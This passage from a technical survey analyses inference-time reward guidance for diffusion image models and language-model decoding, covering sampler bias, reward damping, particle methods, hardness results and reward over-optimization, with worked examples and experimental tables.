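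When the data are Gaussian and the reward is the quadratic above, Dandapanthula and Boffi can calculate the final distribution exactly. Let x be λ times the variance of the base model. Exact tilting divides the variance by 1 + 2x and moves the mean a fraction 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way to a. One-sample guidance multiplies the variance by exp(−2x) and moves the mean by the fraction

√(πx) · exp(−x) · erfi(√x), where erfi(u) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᵘ exp(s²) ds.

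| x | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 67% | 108% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 86% | 126% |

The error is modest at x = 0.25. From about x = 0.85, the mean goes past the point of highest reward, which exact tilting does not do at any strength.

For example, with a base model of mean 0 and variance 1, a reward that peaks at 2, and λ = 1, exact tilting gives an expected reward of −0.78 at a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the base model. One-sample guidance gives a higher expected reward, −0.16, but at 2.9 nats. Exact tilting with λ ≈ 4 would give the same reward at 2.2 nats. Roughly two-thirds of the excess KL divergence over exact tilting at λ = 1 therefore comes from steering harder than the user asked for, and the rest adds no reward.

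Lowering λ doesn't fix this, because no single value gets both the mean and the variance right. At x = 1, cutting λ to 55% of its value would give the correct variance, but the mean would still move 77% of the way to the peak instead of the correct 67%.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also analyze flow map reward guidance, which scores the one ending the model would reach if it continued without noise or guidance. The mean never overshoots, but the samples lose more variety than with one-sample guidance. When λ and the original variance both equal 1, 0.2% of that variance remains, compared with 14% for one-sample guidance and 33% for exact tilting.

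### Why extra samples help so little

With k endings, the sampler follows a weighted average of their gradients, with weights proportional to exp(λ r). Extra endings help because some may land near a by chance, and the sampler can give those more weight. But this benefit grows slowly with k, because the largest of k Gaussian draws lies, on average, at most √(2 log k) standard deviations above the mean. This bound is 2.0 for k = 8 and 3.7 for k = 1,000.

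From this, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the outputs of k-sample guidance stay within a constant times √(log k) of the one-sample outputs. Doubling the limit at k = 8 takes 4,096 samples. The error in the one-sample steering term grows in proportion to the distance from a, so the number of samples needed to correct it grows exponentially with the square of that distance.

### Reward damping

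Since the push is too strong by a known factor, the simplest correction is to divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t), where v_t = s²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²s²)

and s² is the variance of the base model. With λ = s² = 1, the strength is 0.33 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and 0.98 at t = 0.9. This recovers the exact tilt for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and it adds no computation. For images, no single variance is correct, so s becomes another setting to tune.

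In two-dimensional tests on Gaussian mixtures, damping restored the spread of the samples better than k = 8, with an eighth of the computation. It only partly corrected the problem when the reward had two separate peaks, a case the theory doesn't cover. Damping cannot fix flow map reward guidance, because the error there is not a single factor.

### Choosing between distant modes

Real image distributions have many clusters of outputs, or modes, whereas the Gaussian example has one. Steering toward a reward often means moving between modes, for example from pictures in which a sign is misspelled to pictures in which it is correct. The exact steering term can do this because its average includes endings in distant modes, and the exponential lets a high-reward mode dominate that average even if few endings reach it. But a handful of sampled endings will nearly all fall in the mode that the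 sample is already heading for, so they provide little or no information about the others.

Dandapanthula and Boffi show the extreme case with two equal, well-separated clusters on a line. The reward is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left, with λ = 5. Exact tilting would put 99.3% of the samples on the right. But the reward is flat within each cluster, so its gradient is zero and guidance has no effect, however many endings it samples. In their simulation, 50.2% of guided samples ended on the right. Drawing four samples and keeping the one with the highest reward raised this to 93%.

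The step reward suits the argument unusually well. When a smooth bump replaced the step, guidance did shift samples toward the better cluster. A test on a checkerboard falls somewhere in between. It used a small model trained on 18 separate squares and a smooth bump reward for closeness to a point. The total variance of the samples should have been 0.46, but it was 1.93 with one-sample guidance and 1.40 with eight samples, so the samples were too spread out rather than too concentrated. The same approximation can therefore cause too much steering within a mode and too little between modes.

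### Tests on FLUX.1

To check whether this matters for real images, Dandapanthula and Boffi steered FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They used three rewards:

- Blueness, the average blue value minus the average red and green values.
- Masked brightness, the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere.
- ImageReward, the learned preference model.

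Plain guidance toward blueness gave a flat blue picture without the artist or candles from the prompt, and it washed out a fox's orange fur in another picture. Damped guidance also made the pictures very blue but kept the artist, the warm candlelight and the orange fur. When the target was brightness inside a circular mask, plain guidance brightened the circle by removing a welder, while damped guidance kept the welder.

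ImageReward gave similar results. A prompt for an archaeologist brushing talismans produced one with no brush, although the unguided pictures also had problems with this prompt. A prompt for a split scene, with a miner above and below ground, produced a single dramatic scene. The third test used a prompt for a drab market, but ImageReward scored the picture against a description of a vibrant one. Plain guidance brightened the lamps and left everything else washed out. Damping improved all three.

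The sampler probably caused much of the damage in these failures, since damping kept the artist in the picture with the same reward. The failures do resemble the white duck and the missing fly in the experiments on direct noise optimization, where the natural explanation was a reward that left out part of the prompt. Blueness and brightness also leave out part of the prompt. But exact tilting only reweights pictures that the base model makes for the prompt, and nearly all of those should include the artist. Only a very strong tilt would favor the rare ones that don't.

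The evidence for this is limited to six prompts with four images per setting, and no human raters or second scorer judged the results. Damping also weakens the guidance overall, which may itself account for some of the improvement. At the setting used for most prompts, guidance with a nominal strength of 100 starts at about 33 and stays below 50 for most of sampling.

A further test has numbers. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE", and the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word was clearly readable. Over 20 images per method, the average probability of "yes" was:

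| Method | Average probability | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, one sample | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, eight samples | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Plain guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise, so the failure here is over-steering, although Dandapanthula and Boffi describe it as hacking the reward. Damping avoided the drop, but its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error. The eight-sample run used half the strength of the one-sample run, so its higher score may not be due to the extra samples. When only the best of 16 images was kept, none of the guided methods did noticeably better than unguided sampling, which fits the claim that guidance does not easily move samples between modes.

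### Steering with particles

Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that predates diffusion models, can sample the tilted distribution more faithfully. It works on several unfinished samples, called particles, at the same time:

1. Start K particles from pure noise.
2. Move each one forward by a denoising step, with or without guidance.
3. Give each particle a weight based on how much its predicted reward has risen.
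4. Draw K particles from the current set, with repetition, in proportion to their weights. Promising particles multiply and poor ones disappear.
5. Repeat until the samples are finished.

If λ times the predicted reward has risen by 0, 0, 1 and 2 for four particles, their weights are 1, 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the last particle has a 61% chance of filling each place in the next set.

*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) presents DAS, which combines this procedure with gradient guidance. The gradient moves the particles, and the weights then correct for its errors. Each weight includes the step's probability under the base model divided by its probability under guidance. If the gradient pushes a particle somewhere improbable under the base model, the particle's weight falls and it is likely to disappear. Plain guidance has no such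 correction. Under mild conditions, the weighted outputs converge to the exact tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

DAS also increases the strength of the reward gradually, which is called tempering. The strength starts near zero, reaches about half its final value after 50 of the 100 steps, and reaches its full value near step 90. Like reward damping, this keeps guidance weak while the forecasts are poor.

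An experiment on tempering gives some of the best evidence that sampling errors damage images in practice. Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 toward the aesthetic score and used ImageReward as the held-out measure. Without tempering, ImageReward was low even with 32 particles, but four or eight particles were enough to score high on both measures once tempering was added. Both setups used the same base model, scorer and intended tilted distribution, so the damage must have come from the way the sampler approached its target.

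With PickScore as the target, DAS raised the held-out preference scores too. The last column is the average perceptual distance between images, a measure of variety, and PickScore is multiplied by 100 to match the earlier tables:

| Model | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 22.0 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| With DAS | 25.6 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
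| SDXL | 22.5 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| With DAS | 25.5 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 0.61 |

This is the opposite of reward hacking, and variety barely fell on one model and rose on the other. But the result should not be credited to exact sampling. Kim and colleagues used a strength at which exact tilting would favor a picture by a factor of about 22,000 for an advantage of only 0.1 PickScore points on the table's scale, and a few particles cannot represent such an extreme distribution. The experiment supports the claim that this approximation is less harmful than others, but it does not show how the exact tilt at that strength would look.

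Kim and colleagues also report that ordinary guidance methods, including FreeDoM, raise the target reward too little, which seems to contradict Dandapanthula and Boffi. Both findings can be right, because a sampler can overshoot within one mode and still miss a better one. The noise schedule also matters, because exact steering requires one that makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. That schedule is numerically unstable near the start, so practitioners use others, which in the Gaussian case shift the mean too little and leave too much variance. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the older methods used the strength constants from their published code, while DAS came with a search procedure for its own strength.

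### Learning where the reward is

Plain particle steering wastes most of its samples when good outputs are rare, because the base model moves the particles before the weights can correct them. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network during steering to predict which unfinished samples will end well. The sampler multiplies the probability of each next state by this prediction, called a twisting function. The ideal twisting function is h_t, which guidance also approximates.

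Training on a few weighted samples is unstable because one lucky sample can have nearly all the weight. Wang and colleagues therefore first raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 turns weights of 1 and 10,000 into 1 and 100. They choose the power so that each update stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler, then repeat with the improved network.

They compared the method, TRI-TSMC, with best-of-n and with FK-Steering, a particle method that does not learn. On Stable Diffusion v1.5 the target was ImageReward. The held-out measures were HPS, another preference score, and GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes:

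| Method | Images at a time | ImageReward (target) | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| FK-Steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| TRI-TSMC | 4, in two rounds | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

TRI-TSMC had the highest score on ImageReward, the target, but lower held-out scores than best-of-8, which drew the same total number of images. The table reports the best preference score in each set of images, which favors larger sets, so best-of-4 is a useful second comparison. TRI-TSMC scored 0.23 points higher than best-of-4 on ImageReward but barely higher on the held-out measures. All the steered images beat the unsteered ones on every measure, so this isn't reward hacking in the full sense, but the last part of the gain seems specific to ImageReward.

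The method also works on text. Wang and colleagues steered a masked diffusion language model on 15 prompts, generating 900 samples in total. The reward combined low perplexity under GPT-2 with the score of CoLA, a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical. FK-Steering used only the perplexity part. The last column gives the share of word pairs that are not repeats:

| Method | Perplexity | CoLA | Distinct word pairs |
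|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 104.4 | 0.223 | 0.919 |
| Best-of-48 | 44.1 | 0.371 | 0.852 |
| FK-Steering, 48 particles | 36.7 | 0.393 | 0.831 |
| TRI-TSMC, 16 particles in three rounds | 29.8 | 0.727 | 0.774 |

TRI-TSMC optimized the CoLA score directly, so the jump to 0.727 isn't a held-out result. The rise to 0.393 under FK-Steering is better evidence, because that run was steered by perplexity alone. It suggests that moderate steering toward fluent text also made the text more grammatical. Variety fell as perplexity fell. Even exact tilting would be expected to cause some of that loss, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much.

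Diffusion Tree Sampling, by Jain and colleagues, also improves the forecasts. It stores every run in a tree, and when a sample is finished, it uses the reward to update the forecasts for all the noisy states that led to it. As the number of runs goes to infinity, the distribution of the samples approaches the target distribution. When generating images of a given class, the method matched the FID of the best competing method with up to ten times less computation.

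### Why no method is exact in general

All of these guarantees require unlimited particles or runs. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) helps explain why by working out which simple rewards allow efficient exact tilting, assuming the diffusion model's predictions are perfect.

When the reward is a weighted sum v·x of the pixel values, sampling from the tilted distribution takes about as much computation as ordinary sampling. The gradient of the tilted distribution's log density at any noise level equals the base model's gradient at a shifted point, plus a constant. Sampling is also manageable for rewards that grow with the squared distance from zero along a few directions.

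Sampling with a reward for closeness to a target can be NP-hard, even when closeness is measured along a single direction. The proof uses the puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be given plus and minus signs so that the total is zero, as in 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. This puzzle is NP-hard for long lists of large numbers. Suppose the base model chooses d signs at random, which a diffusion model can do perfectly, and the reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the total. Tilting by this reward cuts the weight of every failed choice of signs by a factor of at least exp(d + 5), which outweighs the 2^d possible choices. If a solution exists, solutions therefore make up more than 99% of the tilted distribution, and an efficient sampler would quickly find one.

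The reward in Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example is also a negative square, but it was easy to handle only because the base distribution was Gaussian. Because the numbers in the puzzle can be exponentially large, the hardness result doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the reward's coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues consider such an algorithm unlikely.

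In a follow-up, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) extend the list of manageable rewards to convex functions that depend on only a few directions. They also try a different measure of closeness to the base model, based on how far each sample has to move (the Wasserstein distance). With this measure, the best strategy is to draw a sample x from the base model and replace it with the y that maximizes the reward r(y) minus a penalty for the distance from x. This is efficient for concave rewards, such as closeness to a target.

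The Wasserstein definition of tilting looks unpromising as a way to avoid adversarial artifacts. It searches for a nearby image with a higher score, which is almost exactly what an adversarial attack does, and nothing in the penalty keeps the result realistic. In the paper's illustration, the base samples form two clusters, around −2 and 2, and the reward peaks at 2. Tilting with the KL divergence shifts probability toward the cluster at 2. The Wasserstein version moves the left cluster to around 0, where the base model's density is only about 3% of its peak.

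Neural reward models are neither convex nor concave, and they depend on many directions, so none of these efficient algorithms applies to them.

### Exact sampling from a wrong reward

Even a perfect sampler would not correct the scorer's errors. In the three-output example, exact sampling at λ = 1 returns the broken text about 65% of the time. A cruder method might do better, because a few particles that follow the base model will rarely include the broken text. Improving the sampler can therefore make the results worse when the reward is wrong, because a better sampler reaches more of the outputs that the scorer overrates.

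An exact sampler would give a predictable relationship between strength and reward. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses this relationship to look for the smallest strength that reaches a chosen average reward for each prompt. If the tilting is exact, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that reaches the target. Prompts on which the base model already does well get little or no steering.

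This limits needless exposure to scoring errors, but someone still has to choose the target, and the scorer measures whether the sampler has reached it. In the three-output example, a sampler with a target of 0.8 would stop at λ = 0.5, close to the best setting. It could also reach a target of 5, but only by making broken text the most common output.

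## Token-by-token reward guidance in text

Token-by-token guidance relies on a scorer's ratings of unfinished text. The main methods use these ratings in the same way but train the scorer differently, so a rating of half a response means something different in each.

### One decoding step

For each new token, the sampler does the following:

1. Run the base model on the prefix and keep the k most likely next tokens, with k usually between 10 and 50.
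2. Append each of these tokens to the prefix in turn, and rate the k extended prefixes with the scorer.
3. Add β times the rating to the token's log-probability. Here β is the guidance strength, like λ in the tilted distribution.
4. Rescale the k results so that the probabilities sum to one, and draw a token. A greedy version takes the token with the highest total instead.

Suppose three candidates have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their extended prefixes score 1, 2 and 3. At β = 1, their probabilities become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the greedy version switches from the first token to the second. At β = 2, they become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so the greedy version picks the third, which was originally the least likely. Only differences between the candidates' scores matter. To overtake a token that is 100 times as likely under the base model, a candidate must score more than 4.6/β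 higher.

### What each scorer learns to predict

*ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) trains an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of complete responses. The model picks the preferred response in about 75% of held-out pairs. ARGS then applies it to unfinished responses, which it was not trained on.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had already trained a scorer on unfinished text. Their method, RAD, uses a small language model and texts with a label between 0 and 1, such as how toxic a comment is. If a text has l tokens and label y, and r_t is the rating after t tokens, the loss is

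Σ t (r_t − y)² / Σ t, summed over t = 1, …, l.

The factor t gives longer prefixes more weight. In a 20-token text, the full text gets 9.5% of the weight and the first token gets 0.5%. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label, so a prefix's rating estimates the average label of training texts that begin with it. The scorer stores its computations for earlier tokens and processes only the new one, so RAD adds about 3% to the computation of a 65-billion-parameter base model.

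Controlled decoding, or CD, ties the forecast to the base model. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network to estimate

V(prefix) = E[r(complete response) | prefix],

where the base model writes the rest of the response. One way to do this is to sample complete responses from the base model and train the network to predict the final reward from every prefix. Another is to make each prefix's value match the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and to use the actual reward at the end of the response.

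Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, returned to the Bradley–Terry loss but applied it to truncated pairs, a method they call PARGS (partial ARGS). If a rater preferred one response to another, the first i tokens of the preferred response count as preferred to the first i tokens of the other. Many of these labels are unreliable, since two responses may differ only near the end, but with enough data the errors average out.

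| Method | Training text | What the score of a prefix estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Pairs of complete responses | Nothing that the training loss specifies |
| RAD | All prefixes of labeled texts | The average label of texts that begin this way |
| CD | All prefixes of scored responses | The average reward if the base model finishes the response |
| PARGS | Pairs of truncated responses | How likely the finished response is to be the preferred one |

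### Arbitrary scores for unfinished text

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give prefixes arbitrary scores. They treat a response's score as the sum of contributions from its tokens. Training fixes this sum but not how it divides among the tokens, so the total for a prefix can take any value.

In one example, a reward model gives every prefix a score of zero and every complete response the correct score. Its training loss is as low as possible, but if it guides generation, all the candidates tie at every step except the last, so the base model generates almost the whole response unguided.

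The theorem describes only what the loss allows, and a trained reward model probably carries over some of what it learned to partial answers, since half of a polite answer resembles a polite answer. To check, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and shortened three quarters of them, in equal groups, to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the uncut pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than guessing. With about ten pairs at each length, though, a few different answers would change these figures a lot. The people may also have been guessing when they compared short fragments.

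Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, add an end-of-text marker to each candidate before rating it. This makes the score easier to interpret, because it rates the candidate as a complete answer. But a candidate that scores well as a complete answer is not always a good one to continue from.

### Whether training on prefixes helps

Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks: summarizing forum posts with GPT-2 Large, dialogue with Llama 2 7B, and general instructions with Zephyr 7B. The table gives the average reward over 100 prompts, as rated by a reward model for complete responses and not by the prefix-trained scorer:

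| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| CD | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS beat ARGS on all three tasks with GPT-4 as the judge, but the difference on dialogue could easily be due to chance. PARGS won 73% of the comparisons on summaries. It won 49% to ARGS's 40% on dialogue, and 42% to 35% on instructions. Training on prefixes therefore clearly helped with summaries and made less difference on the other tasks. Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, was far ahead on two of the three tasks.

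CD scored below ARGS on all three tasks. Its scorer is designed for prefixes, but that is evidently not enough if the scorer predicts badly. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble when they applied CD to Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, the average reward fell quickly even at low guidance strengths. With another, the largest gain was 0.06, and doubling the training data did not help. ARGS raised the same base model's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. Wang and colleagues suspect that CD's network did not generalize from its training prompts to the test prompts. CD did work on Qwen3-8B, where it raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09, compared with 3.23 for ARGS.

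### The parallel with noisy images

ARGS has the same basic problem as a clean-image classifier in a diffusion model, because both use a network trained on finished outputs to rate unfinished ones. The sports-ball classifier was barely better than guessing on noisy images, much like the reward model on shortened summaries. One remedy is to train on prefixes, which corresponds to training a classifier on noisy images. Another is CD's forecast of the final reward, which serves the same purpose as the denoised estimate for images.

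But a partial response is still ordinary text, while a very noisy image may show nothing recognizable. This may be why ARGS usually raises its reward without correction, whereas guidance with the uncorrected sports-ball classifier failed completely.

Discrete tokens also remove one source of adversarial artifacts. The sampler compares the scores of k candidate tokens and never follows a gradient, so it cannot add up many imperceptible changes. Each token it chooses must also be among the base model's k most likely. The sampler therefore cannot produce a string of rare tokens that happens to get a high reward if the base model ranks each of them 5,000th.

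The top-k limit is much weaker over a whole response than at a single step. Ten candidates at each of 128 steps allow 10¹²⁸ different responses. If guidance always chose a token with a base probability of 0.1, the base model would produce the resulting response once in 10¹²⁸ samples, a KL divergence of 295 nats. Best-of-16 selection cannot exceed 2.8 nats, so token guidance can move much farther from the base model. Early mistakes also compound, as they do with classifier-free guidance in text.

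Mudgal and colleagues also propose a compromise between the two. The base model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens, the sampler keeps the block with the highest value V, and the process repeats. For a response of L tokens, the KL divergence is at most

(log K − (K − 1)/K) · ⌈L/M⌉.

With K = 4, this is 0.64 nats when one block covers the whole response and 2.5 nats when the response has four blocks. They report that this version can match the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. They compare methods only at divergences below 10 nats, because earlier work had found significant overfitting to the reward beyond that point.

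### Why the steps do not add up to the tilted distribution

Even with perfect forecasts of the average reward, normalizing at each token gives the wrong distribution over whole responses. To see why, subtract the current prefix's score from the scores of all k candidates. This leaves their probabilities unchanged, so each step in effect multiplies a token's probability by exp(β × the change in score). Over a whole response, the changes add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Ignoring the top-k limit, the probability of response y to prompt x is therefore

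q(y) = p(y) · exp(β[r(y) − r(x)]) / (D₁ · D₂ · … · D_T),

where D_t is the average of exp(β × the change in score) over the base model's possible choices for token t.

The tilted distribution has the same numerator up to a constant, but it divides every response by the same number, Z. The product of the D's depends on which tokens came earlier, so it favors some responses over others. The product drops out if every prefix has the score

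(1/β) log E[exp(β r(complete response)) | prefix],

because each D then equals 1. CD estimates the average reward instead, which is the same substitution that biases guidance in diffusion models.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a response can open with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Opening A always leads to a reward of 2, while opening B leads to a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both openings have an average reward of 2, so CD does not favor either one. At β = 1, the results are:

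| Response | Reward | Base model | Exact tilting | CD with perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B, good ending | 4 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| B, bad ending | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Exact tilting favors B because guidance can still avoid the bad ending later. CD doesn't account for this, so its expected reward is 2.96 instead of 3.52. The reward is correct here, so the whole shortfall comes from sampler bias.

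PARGS has a related problem. Rashid and colleagues prove that its next-token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of two tilted distributions, one over prefixes of length i and the other over prefixes of length i − 1. These probabilities generally do not come from any single tilted distribution over complete responses. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch to keep the method fast.

### Fluency and variety as the strength rises

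The early studies mostly measured what strong guidance does to fluency and variety. Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, using prompts that tend to draw it out. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one, as rated by Perspective, an outside service that the steering did not use. Perplexity comes from GPT-2 XL, a larger model. The last column is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text. With k = 20, the results included:

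| β | Worst toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.384 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.93 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 19.97 | 0.76 |

These strengths look large because the ratings lie between 0 and 1. At β = 100, a rating difference of 0.02 between two candidates changes their relative odds by a factor of 7.4.

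Toxicity on the held-out measure kept falling even at the highest strength, so there is no sign of reward hacking on toxicity itself, but the text became less fluent and more repetitive. The same pattern appeared on LLaMA 65B, where β = 500 cut the worst toxicity from 0.337 to 0.133 but raised perplexity from 10.4 to 28.6. However, errors have little chance to compound in continuations of 20 tokens, and toxicity is easier to judge from a few words than helpfulness is.

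Steering toward positive sentiment involved a similar tradeoff. For negative prompts with k = 50, raising β from 10 to 60 increased the share of positive continuations from 22% to 64%, but perplexity rose from 18 to 39. The evaluation is less independent here because the classifier used to measure sentiment and the scorer used for steering were trained on the same movie reviews.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. As guidance strength increased, the average reward rose and then fell. The similarity in meaning between prompt and response remained stable at strengths of 0.5 and 1 but declined when the strength became too large. Khanov and colleagues suggest that strong guidance favors tokens with an immediate reward over the quality of the whole response. The same reward model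 guided the decoding and scored the responses, so the drop in reward was a result of over-steering.

At the paper's chosen guidance strength of 1.5, ARGS achieved an average reward of 6.87, compared with 5.73 for greedy decoding without guidance. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as highly as the greedy one in 64% of 300 comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often ARGS was better.

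PARGS can also over-steer, despite its prefix training. On the summarization task with k = 10, Rashid and colleagues measured average rewards of −0.02, 3.35, 3.88, 3.88 and 2.65 as β rose from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The reward also fell at β = 2.5 with k = 5, but with k = 15 it was still rising, from 2.21 to 2.88, although they describe a decline for every k. No judge rated the summaries in this sweep, so the results cannot show whether reward hacking began before the reward fell.

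### Reward hacking at moderate strength

In a sweep that could detect reward hacking, Wang and colleagues used greedy ARGS to steer Qwen3-8B on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The scorer was a public Skywork reward model. For 300 of the prompts, GPT-4 compared the steered response with the unguided one and scored both for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and relevance.

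Steered responses showed no reward hacking at a guidance strength of 0.5. As the strength rose further, the average reward kept increasing, but the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated the unguided response above the steered one rose past 60%.

This is the clearest case of reward hacking in token-by-token guidance. ARGS found complete responses that the reward model overrated, at least by GPT-4's standards. Inaccurate scores for prefixes cannot fully explain this, because the average reward is calculated from complete responses, the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Such a low win–tie rate is also hard to attribute to GPT-4's biases alone, or only to a few very high scores that raised the average while most responses got worse.

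The experiment does not show that exact tilting would have failed at the same strength. Greedy ARGS always takes the token with the highest total score, so it may reach overrated responses that exact sampling from the tilted distribution would rarely produce.

Wang and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for ARGS in their main experiments but 1.5 for CD. They suggest that ARGS needs weaker guidance because the reward model's ratings of partial responses are less accurate and vary more. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) also uses low strengths for its ARGS baseline, 1.0 on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on four other benchmarks. These strengths do not carry over to other scorers, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the strength.

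### Capping the reward

One simple remedy is to cap the score. In the three-output example, the scorer gave the broken text C a score of 8 and the better answer B a score of 2. Capping scores at 2 cuts C's share at λ = 1 from 65% to 0.5% and raises the expected true reward from 0.256 to 0.721. B and C then have the same score, so their relative probability depends only on the base model, which almost never writes C. A cap of 1 would also keep C rare, but it would halve B's advantage over A, and the expected true reward would be only 0.614.

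In their ARGS sweep, Wang and colleagues tried capping each candidate's score at 5 and at 2. Both caps lowered the average reward below that of uncapped ARGS, but GPT-4 rated the responses more favorably at the higher guidance strengths. With the cap of 2, reward hacking did not appear even at those strengths. The base model and reward model were the same in every run, so the damage depended on the large influence of very high scores.

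They also prove that if all scores lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence from the base model is at most β · T · B for a response of T tokens. The strength β and the cap B therefore matter together. RAD's scores never exceed 1, but a strength of 300 still lets the scorer override the base model almost completely. The bound is very loose, allowing 256 nats with β = 1, B = 2 and 128 tokens. It also assumes random sampling and no negative scores, whereas the capping experiment used greedy decoding and limited only the high scores.

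A cap also discards useful information, because it treats all responses above the limit as equally good. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, on questions from Reddit, capping reduced the average reward of CD from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the 2.95 achieved without guidance. The average reward of ARGS hardly changed, going from 3.26 to 3.29.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a method that keeps the upper limit but moves the useful contrast to the middle of the range. It calculates a threshold m for each prompt and replaces the score r with

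B / (1 + exp(−α(r − m))).

Scores well below m become nearly 0, and scores well above it become nearly B. The setting α controls how abrupt the change is. On HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B, the method raised the average reward of ARGS from 3.23 to 3.33, and GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as highly as those of plain ARGS in 67% of comparisons. Both versions ran at a strength of 0.5, where plain ARGS had shown no reward hacking, so the result is little evidence of how well the method prevents it.

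They also added random noise to the scores during steering. The average reward, measured without noise, was 3.31 with the new method and 3.14 with plain ARGS. But random noise is easier to withstand than a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, which pushes in the same direction at every token.

Limiting scores cannot correct a reward model that ranks ordinary responses badly. Wang and colleagues had the base model write ten responses, without steering, to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with two reward models, UltraRM and the Skywork model. The two disagreed on 40% of pairs and chose the same best response for only 20% of prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. Part of this disagreement reflects real differences between the people whose preferences trained the two models.

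### What over-rewarded text looks like

Khanov and colleagues print sample responses from ARGS at a strength of 1.5. In one, a user asks which materials to look for in a winter glove. The response recommends leather, then begins seven sentences in a row with "They are also". It calls the gloves durable three times, and warm, breathable and versatile twice each. In another, a parent asks how to teach a child addition. The response recommends practice problems, then explains in turn the best way to do them, to discuss difficult points, to ask questions, and so on. Five sentences contain "the best way to".

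Both appear as examples of better responses, and they at least attempt an answer, whereas the unguided model said that it did not understand the question about gloves and that it was not a teacher. Each sentence is fluent and agreeable by itself, but the later ones add almost nothing. One would expect this if another positive statement raises the score at every step and nothing penalizes the repetition.

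The examples do not prove that the reward model caused the repetition. Greedy decoding is known to produce loops, and in another sample the unguided model's response contains the same question about strings of lights three times. On average, ARGS responses were slightly less repetitive than unguided ones. A proper test would compare the reward model's scores for the glove answer with and without its last five sentences.

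If these responses do exploit the reward model, they do it differently from the fine patterns that raise an image's preference score. The text consists of likely words in grammatical sentences, so a perplexity check would probably miss it, but a person who reads to the end can easily tell something is wrong.

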